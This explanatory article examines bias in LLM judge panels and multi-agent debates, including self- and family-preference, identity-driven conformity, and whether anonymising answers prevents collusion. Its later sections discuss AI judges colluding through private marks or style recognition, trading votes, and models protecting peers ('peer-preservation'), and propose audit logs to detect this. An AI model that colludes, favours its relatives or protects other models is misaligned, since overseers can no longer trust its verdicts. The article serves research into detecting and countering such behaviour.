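Zubeldia and colleagues mention only the review and the error records as the judges' input, and do not say whether the judges saw names. They explicitly describe blinding only for a human check on one paper, in which the annotator agreed with the panel on 127 of 132 decisions.

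### Leaving out own-family votes

The simplest addition to blinding is to ignore every vote for a model's answer that comes from that model or its relatives. In this example, Ash and Birch are again the only related models.

| Judge | Score for Ash's answer | Score for Elm's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | 9 | 7.5 |
| Birch | 9 | 7.5 |
| Cedar | 7 | 7.5 |
| Elm | 7 | 8.5 |
| Average of all votes | 8.0 | 7.75 |
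| Average without self-votes | 7.67 | 7.5 |
| Average without own-family votes | 7.0 | 7.5 |

Ash wins if every vote counts. It still wins without self-votes, because Birch's score of 9 for Ash still counts. Elm wins only when the program also excludes that score.

Ignoring self-scores works without knowing the size or direction of a judge's bias. This is useful because results from Yang and colleagues suggest that some models mark themselves down. Deducting half a point from every self-score would make those models' scores even less accurate, whereas ignoring self-scores treats models that overrate themselves and models that underrate themselves alike.

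But Ash's and Birch's 9s may be right, and the remaining judges may differ in strictness. Ash's score now comes from Cedar and Elm, while Elm's comes from Ash, Birch and Cedar. If Elm scores every other model's answer a point too low, the 7 it gave Ash should be an 8, and the two answers tie at 7.5. With scores from many questions, a program can correct for strictness much as Popov did.

Whether to ignore the votes also depends on the number of questions. Suppose Ash and Birch each add b points to Ash's score, the two outside judges are unbiased, and every individual score has independent random noise with a standard deviation of σ. Averaged over N questions, the expected squared error in Ash's score is

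b²/4 + σ²/(4N) with all four votes

σ²/(2N) with the two outside votes

Ignoring the family's votes gives the smaller error when the bias b is greater than σ/√N. The bias has to be larger than the noise for a single question, but only larger than a tenth of the noise for 100 questions. A league table should therefore nearly always leave out own-family votes. A council that picks one answer for a user, however, may lose more from having fewer judges than it gains from removing the bias.

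Fewer votes also mean more ties. When Zubeldia and colleagues removed one family from their panel, only two judges remained, and the rule for counting split votes affected the result more than which family they removed. According to the full panel, the researchers' own reviewing system had found 70.6% of the astrophysics errors. This figure fell as low as 63.3% if split votes counted as misses, but stayed within 1.7 points of the original if they counted as successes, whichever family was removed.

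### Mixing model families

Family preferences partly cancel out in a panel with one judge from each family. If four judges compare a Gemma answer with a Llama answer, the Gemma and Llama judges favour opposite sides. Based on the estimates from Awuni and colleagues, Gemma's net advantage would be roughly (8.4 − 3.4)/4 = 1.25 points. Without the Llama judge, nothing would offset the Gemma judge's preference.

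In their experiment, panels in which a judge was related to only one of the two authors gave a different outcome from the balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. Not all of this is due to family preference, because changing the judges also changes the panel's other preferences and errors. Removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes. A panel made up only of Gemma judges differed from the balanced one in 58.3% of comparisons, mainly because Gemma tended to pick whichever answer came first.

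The default LLM Council has one model from each of four developers, so excluding self-votes also removes all own-family votes and leaves three judges for every answer. Adding a second model from one developer would give that developer's answers a favourable own-family vote that the others lack. Neither mixing families nor excluding votes helps against a preference that all the judges share, such as one for long answers.

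### Asking narrower questions

Yang and colleagues tried to reduce self-preference by changing the prompt so that the judge had to compare the two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity before choosing the better one. They wanted to stop a single attractive feature, such as a familiar style, from deciding the verdict.

The prompt reduced the bias by 31.5% on average across four models with strong self-preference. But LongCat's bias fell by 69.9%, so the bias of the other three must have fallen by less than a fifth on average. The judges still recognised clearly better answers about as well as before. Asking them to explain their reasoning first did not reliably reduce the bias and sometimes slightly increased it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* also found only limited evidence that step-by-step reasoning reduces self-preference once the baseline is in place.

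It is unclear how the new prompt worked. Yang and colleagues describe the final verdict as a majority vote over the five criteria, but the printed prompt asks the judge to decide on overall quality and allows only a single letter as output. The output therefore leaves out the five comparisons, and the program can't check that the judge made them. In the medical study, where judges used five similar criteria, self-preference was almost the same with and without them. A council could enforce the majority rule by asking for the five verdicts separately and counting them itself, but none of these studies tested whether that works better.

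## Hiding who said what in debates between models

A judge in a council ranks other models' answers without changing its own, but a model in a *multi-agent debate* can revise its answer. Each agent (a running copy of a model) answers a question, reads what one or more other agents wrote, and answers again. After one or more rounds, the program usually takes the majority answer. Debate is meant to help agents correct wrong answers after reading better arguments.

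Mistakes can also spread this way. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) cites experiments by Wynn and colleagues in which accuracy fell as debates went on, even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones, because agents gave up correct answers under peer pressure.

Many debate prompts never name the models but do tell each agent which answer is its own. A standard prompt introduces the agent's earlier answer as "your most recent opinion" and the rest as "other agents' opinions". The agent may then ignore a good objection because it trusts its own opinion too much, or abandon a correct answer because it trusts the other agents too much.

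### The identity-weight model

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, measured what agents do after disagreeing with a single peer. They define two rates:

Conformity = P(new answer is the peer's previous answer | the two disagreed)

Obstinacy = P(new answer is the agent's own previous answer | the two disagreed)

The rates can add up to less than 1, because an agent can also switch to a third answer. Besides agents that conformed out of bias, the conformity rate counts agents that switched because the peer had the better argument and agents that would have changed their answer anyway. To separate these cases, *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Hao et al., 2026) also had agents reconsider without seeing any peer's answer.

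Choi and colleagues model an agent's beliefs as points spread over the possible answers. The more points an answer has, the more likely the agent is to give it. When the agent reads the previous round, it adds w_own points to its own earlier answer and w_peer points to its peer's. These are the *identity weights*. If a_own and a_peer are the points the two answers had before, and T is the total of all points afterwards, then

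Conformity = (a_peer + w_peer)/T

Obstinacy = (a_own + w_own)/T

Subtracting obstinacy from conformity gives

Δ = (a_peer − a_own)/T + (w_peer − w_own)/T

The first part is the belief term, which depends on how plausible the agent already found each answer. The second is the identity term, which depends only on whose answer it was.

Suppose Ash answered B and Elm answered C. Ash has a belief of 3 in its own answer and 2 in Elm's, and gives its own answer a weight of 1 and Elm's a weight of 4. These four numbers add up to 10.

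| | Own weight | Peer's weight | Conformity | Obstinacy | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 1 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.20 |
| With equal weights | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.10 |

With labels, Ash will probably switch to C, although it found B more plausible. With equal weights, it will probably keep B.

The *Identity Bias Coefficient* (IBC) is Δ with labels minus Δ without them. If hiding the labels makes the weights equal, the IBC here is 0.20 − (−0.10) = 0.30, which matches the identity term of (4 − 1)/10. A positive IBC means the labels push the agent towards its peer's answer, and a negative one means they push it towards its own.

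The match depends on the weights adding up to 5 in both rows. If Ash gave each unlabelled answer a weight of 1, the total would be 7 and the IBC would be 0.34. With weights of 4, the total would be 13 and the IBC 0.28. Removing labels may change the total, but the error is limited. In this example, the IBC stays between 0.2 and 0.4 for any equal weights.

### Debates between copies of one model

Choi and colleagues tested five models on difficult science questions (GPQA), professional medicine questions (from MMLU), sentence completion (HellaSwag) and school mathematics (GSM8K). Each debate had five agents, all copies of the same model, and each agent read one peer's answer. The anonymised prompt listed the agent's own answer and its peer's as "Agent Opinion 1" and "Agent Opinion 2", in random order. The table shows Δ after the first round of debate, first with labels and then without.

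| Model | GPQA | MMLU medicine | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.124 → 0.026 | 0.151 → −0.157 | 0.261 → 0.009 | 0.169 → 0.089 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.005 → −0.082 | −0.082 → −0.067 | 0.036 → −0.064 | −0.302 → −0.157 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.392 → 0.061 | 0.435 → 0.027 | 0.507 → −0.032 | 0.124 → −0.096 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.298 → 0.036 | 0.608 → 0.024 | 0.392 → 0.081 | 0.036 → −0.054 |
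| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.040 → −0.036 | 0.236 → 0.036 | 0.180 → −0.069 | 0.190 → 0.111 |

The largest change was for Qwen 32B on the medicine questions. With labels, it switched to its peer's answer in 80.0% of disagreements and kept its own in 19.2%. Without labels, the figures were 51.2% and 48.8%. The IBC was positive in 18 of the 20 cases, so the labels usually shifted agents towards adopting their peers' answers rather than keeping their own. Both exceptions were Mistral, on medicine and mathematics.

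Without labels, Δ should average zero however biased the model is, because the agents are copies of one model. Either copy could equally well have written B or C, and the anonymised prompt doesn't show which answer belongs to the agent reading it. The figures with labels are more informative, because the belief term also averages out between copies and leaves mostly the effect of the prompt.

Some values are still far from zero without labels, such as −0.157 for Llama on medicine. Choi and colleagues give no margins of error. The 95% margin would be about ±0.09 with 400 disagreements and about ±0.19 with 100, so the Llama figure could be due to chance.

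The deference is surprising because Chae and colleagues found that judges rated work higher when it was labelled "your own". The wording of the standard debate prompt may explain the difference. An agent could read the instruction to consider "these agents' opinions" and provide "an updated response" as a request to change its answer. The standard prompt also always puts the agent's own answer first, while the anonymised prompt shuffles the two answers. The IBC therefore combines the effects of labels, order and wording. An experiment could isolate the effect of the labels by keeping the standard prompt and swapping which answer is labelled "yours".

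### Fewer lost answers, but little change in accuracy

Choi and colleagues also counted how often agents switched from a right answer to a peer's wrong one, and from a wrong answer to a peer's right one. For Qwen 32B on medicine, removing the labels reduced the rate of harmful switches by 64.3% and the rate of helpful ones by 14.9%.

These percentages and the conformity rates give a rough estimate of how often Qwen gave up right answers and corrected wrong ones. If one of the two answers was right in every disagreement, Qwen gave up about 68% of its right answers with labels and 24% without. It corrected about 92% of its wrong answers with labels and 78% without. Under the same assumption, it ended up right in about 62% of disagreements with labels and 77% without.

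Even so, accuracy stayed largely the same for the three models that Choi and colleagues checked: Qwen 7B, Qwen 32B and GPT-OSS. The labels matter only when agents disagree. If agents disagreed on one answer in ten, a 15-point gain on those answers would raise overall accuracy by only 1.5 points, and the final majority vote could hide some of that gain.

The identity-weight model predicts no gain. If every agent has a 60% chance of giving the right answer, then on average 60% of the points added during debate go to the right answer, and its expected share stays at 60%. This is true for any identity weights, so in the model, deference doesn't reduce average accuracy either. If the gain in Qwen's disagreements is real, it probably comes from agents weighing the arguments, which the identity-weight model leaves out.

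Identity labels can also help an agent keep a right answer. Choi and colleagues looked at five GPQA cases in which a Llama agent kept its right answer with labels but lost it without them. In four of the cases without labels, the agent weighed the answers equally and chose the wrong one. In the fifth, it wrote at length and never gave a final answer.

### Whether removing labels makes the weights equal

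Choi and colleagues argue that without labels, an agent has no basis for weighting its own answer differently from another agent's. The argument is reasonable for copies of one model, whose texts share a style. It doesn't hold for Ash and Elm, because Ash may recognise its own text or simply find it more familiar.

Suppose that without labels, Ash gives its own answer a weight of 3 and Elm's a weight of 2. Conformity is then 0.4, obstinacy is 0.6 and Δ is −0.20. The IBC is 0.40, although the identity term with labels is still 0.30. The calculation includes Ash's remaining self-preference in the belief term, so the anonymised debate wrongly appears free of identity bias.

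A value of zero is also no longer a useful check, because Ash and Elm may have different beliefs, and a model that is better at medicine should keep its answer more often. Testing for equal weights in a mixed debate would require changing the style of the answers without changing their arguments.

The study's test of "heterogeneous" agents gave copies of the same model different personas: assistant, doctor, psychologist, mathematician and programmer. The table shows the results on the medicine questions.

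| Model | Δ with labels | Δ without labels | IBC | IBC without personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.457 | 0.083 | 0.374 | 0.408 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.445 | 0.055 | 0.390 | 0.584 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.193 | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.200 |

Anonymisation still removed most of the gap, but giving a model a persona changes its style and knowledge much less than switching to a different model would. No result covers a debate between different models, such as Qwen and Llama.

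Hiding identities could also hide useful information about expertise. With Qwen 7B, removing labels cut conformity to the doctor from 52.2% to 34.8% and to the assistant from 64.3% to 42.9%. Choi and colleagues conclude that anonymity reduced deference to both equally. However, the printed prompt identifies peers only by number, so even with labels the agents apparently didn't know which peer was the doctor. The samples may also have been tiny, since the percentages match 12 and 8 out of 23 cases for the doctor and 9 and 6 out of 14 for the assistant.

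### Why an unnamed majority still has influence

Most debates have more than one peer, and equal weights don't stop a majority from outweighing a single agent. Suppose Ash again has a belief of 3 in B and 2 in C, but Birch, Cedar and Elm all answered C. If each of the four answers gets a weight of 2.5, Ash switches with a probability of (2 + 7.5)/15 = 0.63, compared with 0.45 against one unnamed peer.

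Because this pull is present with and without labels, the IBC does not measure it. When Choi and colleagues gave Qwen 7B four disagreeing peers instead of one, the IBC fell on all four tests. This shows that the labels made less difference, but the agents did not necessarily conform less. Following a majority can be sensible if its members reached their answers independently, though Krishnan's concern that councils favour shared ideas applies here too.

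In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) compared named and unnamed majorities. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on 400 humanities questions that it could answer correctly with high confidence on its own. The prompt also contained arguments for a wrong answer, written by Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models. The table shows how often Llama switched to a wrong answer.

| Presentation of the arguments | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
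|---|---|---|
| Named models, with a line saying that all three agree | 75.75% | 30.25% |
| Unnamed "perspectives", with the same kind of line | 81.00% | 45.50% |
| Unnamed "perspectives", without that line | 35.75% | 10.25% |
| Presented as Llama's own earlier messages | 97.75% | 93.00% |

Removing the names didn't make Llama less likely to switch its answer. With strong arguments, the difference between named and unnamed models was small, and the margins of error overlapped. With weak arguments, Llama switched 15 points more often when the models were unnamed. Removing the line about agreement had a much larger effect, 45 points with strong arguments, even though all three arguments still supported the same answer.

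The twelve main conditions don't include named models without that line, so they can't show the effect of names alone. The prompt also made Llama answer without reasoning first, and a model that can work through the arguments might resist more.

The last row of the table matters when anonymising a debate because chat models receive their own earlier messages in a different format from a user's messages. If a program removes the words "your opinion" but leaves the agent's earlier answer in that format, the agent can still tell which answer is its own.

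Including a dissenting peer reduced switching much more than hiding names did. A single peer arguing for the right answer cut the switching rate by 54 to 73 percentage points, depending on the format. A program can't add such a peer on demand when the right answer is unknown, but it can avoid summarising a debate as unanimous.

### Claimed agreement among named models

Dahlia Shehata and Ming Li of the University of Waterloo tested newer models in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), but not in a live debate. According to AlphaSignal AI's *How LLMs Compute the Right Answer, Then Match the Swarm’s Wrong One*, they gave a single model a fixed prompt containing a wrong identification number, three linked facts that led to the right one, and irrelevant log entries. When the prompt named two or more models as auditors, it also stated that they had agreed on the wrong number.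 These auditors were only names in the text and contributed no arguments.

GPT-5.4 solved all the tasks in a group built around the coding benchmark SWE-bench when there were no auditors, but 23% of them when there were two. A judge model also scored the reasoning from 1 to 5 for its use of the three facts. Shehata and Li defined the "Sovereignty Gap" as the average score divided by 5, minus the share of correct answers. When the auditors were Claude and GPT, in that order, the gap was 3.55/5 − 0.21 = 0.50.

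They interpret a large gap as a sign that the model worked out the right answer and then gave the wrong one to match the group. Subtracting one number from the other can't establish this, because the two measure different things. A score of 3.55 out of 5 for citing facts doesn't mean the model reached the right answer 71% of the time.

The study varied the number, order and mix of named auditors. AlphaSignal AI doesn't describe a condition with unnamed auditors, so the reported results can't show how much hiding the names would help.

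One result suggests that names matter. In one group of tasks, GPT-5.4 solved 37% when the prompt listed the auditors as Claude and GPT, and 61% when it listed them as GPT and Claude. With 100 tasks per order, chance alone is unlikely to produce such a gap, although it is the largest of many comparisons. Removing the names would make the two prompts identical, so the gap would disappear. But GPT-5.4 might then solve 61% of the tasks, 37% or even fewer, because the prompt would still include the claim that the auditors agreed.

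AlphaSignal AI recommends having each model work out its answer before it sees any others, and removing model names before combining verdicts. Answering independently first helps whether the pressure to conform comes from the other models' names or from how many of them agree.

*Silent Dissent* (2026) provides more direct evidence that agents can agree outwardly without dropping their original view. The researchers read agents' internal activity as the agents gave in to a unanimous majority. In three of four models, the researchers could still find the fact behind the original answer in some agents that had given in. How readily agents joined the majority also depended on what they saw of their own earlier answer, so results from hiding that answer may not apply to showing it without a label, or vice versa.

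### When the judge reads the debate

Debate can also affect a judge that didn't take part in it. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026), an agent answered a question, read the opinions of six people with invented names, and answered again. Six LLM judges then rated the same final answer from 1 to 5, once on its own and once with the six opinions.

Seeing the opinions changed the judges' ratings even though the answer was the same. It made the peers' influence on the agent look larger with some judges and smaller with others. Averaging over a panel could hide this because the changes would partly cancel out, but a system with a single judge or chairman has no other ratings to offset the change.

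The experiment shows that a judge's verdict on an answer can depend on the discussion around it. It compared seeing all six named opinions with seeing none, so it doesn't show whether removing only the names would have made the ratings more stable. A program that needs a verdict on the answer alone should leave out the discussion as well as the names.

The agents in this experiment also lost more from wrong peers than they gained from right ones. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had found a similar imbalance when they varied how many simulated peers agreed and whether those peers had titles suggesting authority. Some of this imbalance may arise because an agent that is usually right has more correct answers to lose than wrong ones to fix.

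Judges can't be relied on to catch these losses. Guerra and colleagues gave judges answers known to be correct, and the judges rated only 73.3% of those answers 4 or 5. The share rose to 97.5% when the prompt included the correct answer for comparison.

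## Whether anonymity prevents collusion

Collusion requires an arrangement between judges, not just shared preferences. For it to work, each judge has to identify its partner's answer, have a reason to favour it, and either communicate with the partner or expect the favour to be returned.

| Requirement | What hiding names removes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the partner's answer | The most direct clue | Style, labels that never change, any private mark in the text |
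| A reason to favour it | Reputation and history attached to the name | Rewards for ranking well |
| Communication or an expected return | Nothing directly | Messages, memory of earlier rounds, verdicts that judges can see |

Anonymity hinders collusion mainly by making the partner's answer hard to identify. If Ash has agreed to rank Cedar first but can't tell which answer is Cedar's, picking at random from the other three answers will help Cedar a third of the time and one of Cedar's competitors the rest of the time.

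A mark in the text that only colluding models understand would identify the model that wrote it just as a name would, even after the responses are shuffled. If a model always has the same neutral label, as GPT-5.1 does with "Response A" in the default LLM Council, judges that remember earlier questions could also identify it by that label.

### Finding a partner by style

Earlier experiments found that judges barely recognise their own short programs, but longer prose is easier to attribute. Dietrich (2026), in *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, had four models analyse political statements and then asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 which of the four had written each unnamed analysis. Claude was right for about 70% of 900 texts, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Llama 3.3 70B did no better than guessing on a smaller sample.

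Claude recognised 96.9% of Gemini's texts, 79.1% of its own, 62.2% of GPT's and 43.6% of Mistral's. Some clues were crude, such as GPT-5.2's repeated use of "not verifiable as stated" and Gemini models' occasional mentions that Google trained them. With 40 labelled examples, Claude's score rose to 99.6%. A council member would have such examples if its memory included earlier rounds in which names were visible.

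The study shows that a capable judge can sometimes identify a particular model's answer when no name is attached. However, it gave Claude a list of the four candidates, which makes the task easier, and it did not test whether recognising an author changes a verdict.

### Why strangers return favours

Human reviewers collude even when they have never met. Xing and Brian (2026), in *Looking for Bidding Teammates*, describe researchers who recruit strangers on public platforms before a conference. The partners tell each other which submissions are theirs, bid to review each other's work, and promise high scores. Hiding authors' names doesn't prevent this, because the partners already know which submissions to bid on.

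Xing and Brian ask why anyone keeps such a promise. Suppose Ann and Ben review each other's papers. The recipient of an inflated review gains b, and its writer loses c through the extra effort and the risk of punishment. Ann's payoffs are as follows.

| | Ben inflates | Ben is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Ann inflates | b − c | −c |
| Ann is honest | b | 0 |

Ann does better by c if she is honest, whatever Ben does. Raising b doesn't change this, because b depends on Ben's review, not hers. Ben is in the same position. If both foresee this, neither has a reason to bid on the other's paper, so neither should reveal a submission or answer a recruitment post.

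Repeated dealings change the calculation. Authors see the reviews of their own papers, so Ann finds out whether Ben kept his promise. Another deadline comes a few months later, and the recruitment group remembers who cheated. In the model, the arrangement can last if

δ ≥ c/b + c_b/(ρb)

where δ is how much the next round counts, including the chance that the partnership survives until then. The cost of using up a bid is c_b, and ρ is the chance that the bid leads to an assignment. With b = 10, c = 3, c_b = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, δ must be at least 0.4. If ρ falls to 0.1, the threshold rises to 0.8.

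Finding a partner to collude with is risky because a stranger may report the model that reveals a submission first. If being reported means a loss of L and a lasting partnership brings a gain of W, revealing is worthwhile when the chance that the stranger will cooperate rather than report is at least L/(W + L), which falls as W rises. With L = 20 and W = 30, the minimum is 40%.

Random assignment makes it harder for partners to check on each other. If Ben never reviews Ann's paper, she can't tell whether he bid and was unlucky or didn't bid at all. In one simulation, random assignment cut ρ from 0.673 to 0.311. To avoid breaking up too many partnerships through bad luck, partners then had to forgive at least 6.19 missed rounds in a row. But if they forgave more than 5.42, a partner could gain by no longer bidding, so no rule could both preserve enough partnerships and keep partners bidding.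 Xing and Brian had no real bidding data for the simulation and had to assume values for the benefit of an inflated review and the penalty.

### Where the analogy with models fails

Some features of a council would make collusion easier than at a conference. Every judge usually ranks every answer, so partners don't need bids or luck to be assigned each other's work. Moving an answer up a ranking also takes no extra effort, whereas a human reviewer has to write a favourable review that convinces the other reviewers. If c is zero, Ann loses nothing by keeping her promise, so she no longer faces a dilemma.

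But a typical council lacks the incentives that sustain collusion among human reviewers. In the default LLM Council, no memory carries over from one question to the next, so a judge can't be rewarded later for a favour. Coming first also brings a model no benefit unless its training or instructions reward winning.

A council can also weaken the motive through its voting rule. Margalit and colleagues connect model panels to research on impartial peer selection, which studies how competitors can assess each other without controlling their own selection. An impartial rule would stop Ash from helping itself by marking down Elm. It wouldn't by itself stop Ash and Cedar from trading favours, since each could still help the other.

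In the human model, Ann's and Ben's choices are also separate, but two copies of the same language model, given the same prompt, will often make the same choice. If one tends to favour its copy, the other probably does too, so they may help each other without messages, shared history or future dealings. This would look the same in the results as family preference.

### Returned votes in NomicLaw

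There is almost no direct evidence on collusion between LLM judges. The nearest experiments measure whether judges return votes, protect a familiar model, or move towards a peer's score. None compares how often judges collude when names are visible and when they are hidden.

In *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025), ten open models played a law-making game about dilemmas such as a self-driving car collision. In each of five rounds, every agent proposed a rule, justified it, and voted for one proposal, which could be its own. A winning proposal earned 10 points. Agents could see all earlier proposals, votes, justifications and scores.

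The *reciprocity index* is the share of opportunities an agent takes to vote for another agent that supported it in the previous round. It averaged 0.16 in groups of ten different models and 0.45 in groups of five copies of one model. Hota and Jokinen take this as a sign that identical models trade votes more.

Much of the difference comes from group size. An agent that votes at random for one of the others will return a vote 1/9 of the time (0.11) in a group of ten and 1/4 of the time (0.25) in a group of five. Group size also explains the rise in the density of votes from 0.11 to 0.25, which the study treats as evidence of closer mutual support. When each agent casts one vote, ten agents always cast 10 of 90 possible votes and five agents always cast 5 of 20, whatever they prefer.

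Returned votes still exceed these simple baselines, by 0.05 and 0.20, but stable preferences could explain the excess. If two agents prefer each other's proposals and neither changes its vote, the index counts both votes as returned. Agents in the identical groups repeated their previous round's vote 57% of the time, compared with 28% in the mixed groups. It would be evidence of an exchange if Ash voted for Cedar more often after receiving Cedar's vote than at other times.

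The scoring gives another reason to doubt that the agents were coordinating. If all ten voted for themselves, they would tie and receive 5 points each, for a total of 50, compared with 10 for a single winner. But in the mixed groups, models voted for themselves only 3% to 44% of the time.

The agents could track each other across rounds, and their justifications often named the agent they supported. It is unclear from the article whether these names revealed the underlying models, and the study had no anonymous version for comparison. An agent can return a favour to "Agent 3" as easily as to "Llama 3" if the label refers to the same agent in the next round. A panel whose judges remember earlier questions therefore needs new labels for every question.

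### Past dealings and anonymous peers

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (ICML 2026), models told of past dealings with another model acted to protect it, more so if it had been cooperative. Under anonymity, a judge can't connect an answer with past dealings because it doesn't know who wrote it. The history may matter more than the fact that the other party is an AI. In a replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, four models given the same history with either an AI or a human employee protected the AI no more strongly than the human.

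*Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (Dietrich, 2026) comes closest to testing this with anonymous peers. Three models scored political statements from a critical, a balanced and a charitable point of view. If their scores differed enough, each model received the other two models' scores and reasoning and could revise its own. Dietrich measured how far the models moved towards their peers, with and without model names, using 30 statements and five runs of each.

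A positive number in the two middle columns means the advocates moved further towards their peers when names were visible. Each comparison had its own run with all names visible, and the last column shows how much those two runs differed.

| Advocates | Names hidden only in peers' scores | Names hidden everywhere | Difference between the two runs with names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude | −0.009 | +0.030 | 0.019 |
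| Three copies of Gemini | −0.018 | +0.037 | 0.062 |
| Three copies of GPT | +0.003 | +0.087 | 0.009 |
| One of each | +0.003 | −0.031 | 0.037 |

Dietrich argues that names in different parts of the system had opposite effects, which cancelled out unless the program hid them everywhere. The data are too noisy to support this explanation. None of the differences was statistically significant, and for Gemini and the mixed group, repeating the same condition changed the result more than hiding all the names did.

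Even a clear effect would be weak evidence about collusion, because the advocates were scoring politicians' statements rather than each other's work, and an advocate gained nothing when a peer moved towards its score.

### Agreement without collusion

Judges can agree often without influencing each other. If two judges each answer 90% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, they will both be right on 81%. Shared mistakes are better evidence of influence than shared correct answers, but two models can also both be wrong because a question is hard.

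Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, therefore count only the shared failures that difficulty doesn't explain. For models i and j and T questions, their *Behavioral Entanglement Index* (BEI) is

BEI = (1/T) Σ a_t^w (Y_it Y_jt − p_it p_jt)

Y_it is 1 if model i gets question t wrong and 0 otherwise, so Y_it Y_jt is 1 only when models i and j both fail. The probabilities that each model fails a question of that difficulty are p_it and p_jt, and their product is the chance that both fail if the models are independent. The weight a_t is the share of the other models that got the question right. Raising it to the power w gives more influence to failures on easy questions, where a shared mistake is more surprising.

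Suppose Ash and Cedar answer 1,000 questions that 90% of the other models get right, and each fails 100 of them. If their errors were independent, both would fail the same question about 10 times. If this happens 40 times, the excess is 30 in 1,000, or 0.03, and with w = 1 the BEI is 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.027. On questions that each fails 80% of the time, we would expect 640 joint failures in 1,000 by chance alone.

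A second measure is whether two models choose the same wrong option more often than the options' popularity would predict. If three wrong options are equally popular, two independent models that both answer wrongly will agree a third of the time. If one option attracts 80% of wrong answers and the others 10% each, they will agree 66% of the time.

Kuai and colleagues tested 18 models from six families and found dependence within and across families. The models were answering test questions, with no partner to favour, so this was not collusion. Anonymity could not prevent this dependence, which doesn't require knowing who wrote an answer.

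The study also tested whether three judges were too generous to models whose mistakes they shared. It measured how much less reliable a judge's "correct" verdicts were for a given model than overall. This drop in reliability correlated with BEI at 0.51 on the main test and 0.44 on a mathematics test.

Weak models may explain part of that link. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, whoever wrote them. Its "correct" verdicts will be right 97% of the time for a model that answers 90% of questions correctly, but only 76% of the time for one that answers half correctly. A weak model also has more failures to share, which leaves room for a higher BEI. A standardised correlation that also adjusted for difficulty had no significant link with the judges' generosity on either test.

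Using the dependence scores to weight the three judges' votes raised accuracy from 84.7% with a majority vote to 88.2%, barely more than the 88.1% from weighting the judges by accuracy alone.

Establishing collusion would first require comparing Ash's reviews of the same answers from Cedar with and without Cedar's identity hidden. If Ash's extra support for Cedar disappears when Ash can't identify Cedar's answers, shared errors can't explain that support. Distinguishing collusion from ordinary reputation bias would then require evidence of messages or returned favours.

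### Keeping the names for auditors

Anonymity can also hide favouritism from the people who run a panel. In the earlier example of a four-model council, Cedar and Elm ranked each other first, while Ash and Birch both ranked Cedar last. This means little on one question, but the same pattern over a thousand questions would deserve investigation. If the program shuffles the answers each time and doesn't record which letter stood for which model, nobody can see the pattern.

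In *From Safety Risk to Design Principle*, Dietrich (2026) proposes removing model names from the judge's input but keeping them in a log. The program would match names to answers only after recording the judge's decision. Dietrich did not test the proposal, but it would take little work, and the judge would receive no more information than if the program deleted the names.

The same proposal keeps labels such as "Critical Advocate" because the judge needs them to identify each advocate's role. If Gemini always has the critical role, the label identifies it to anyone who knows that. Varying which model has each role would avoid this.

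The log should record every judge's full ranking, the order in which it saw the answers, and the model behind each label, because averages can hide collusion. In Xing and Brian's simulation, when the most sophisticated colluders made up 5% of reviewers, they pushed 70 honest papers out of the conference, but the average quality of accepted papers fell by only 0.002 standard deviations. An auditor should check whether two models consistently rank each other higher than the other judges rank them.

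Such a pair may still just have similar preferences rather than be colluding. Rewording the answers wouldn't show which is true, because it could remove both a private mark and a familiar style.

Judges shouldn't have access to the log, because a model that could see who had ranked it first would know which model to rank highly in return. Human colluders can enforce their agreements for a similar reason, since authors see their reviews.
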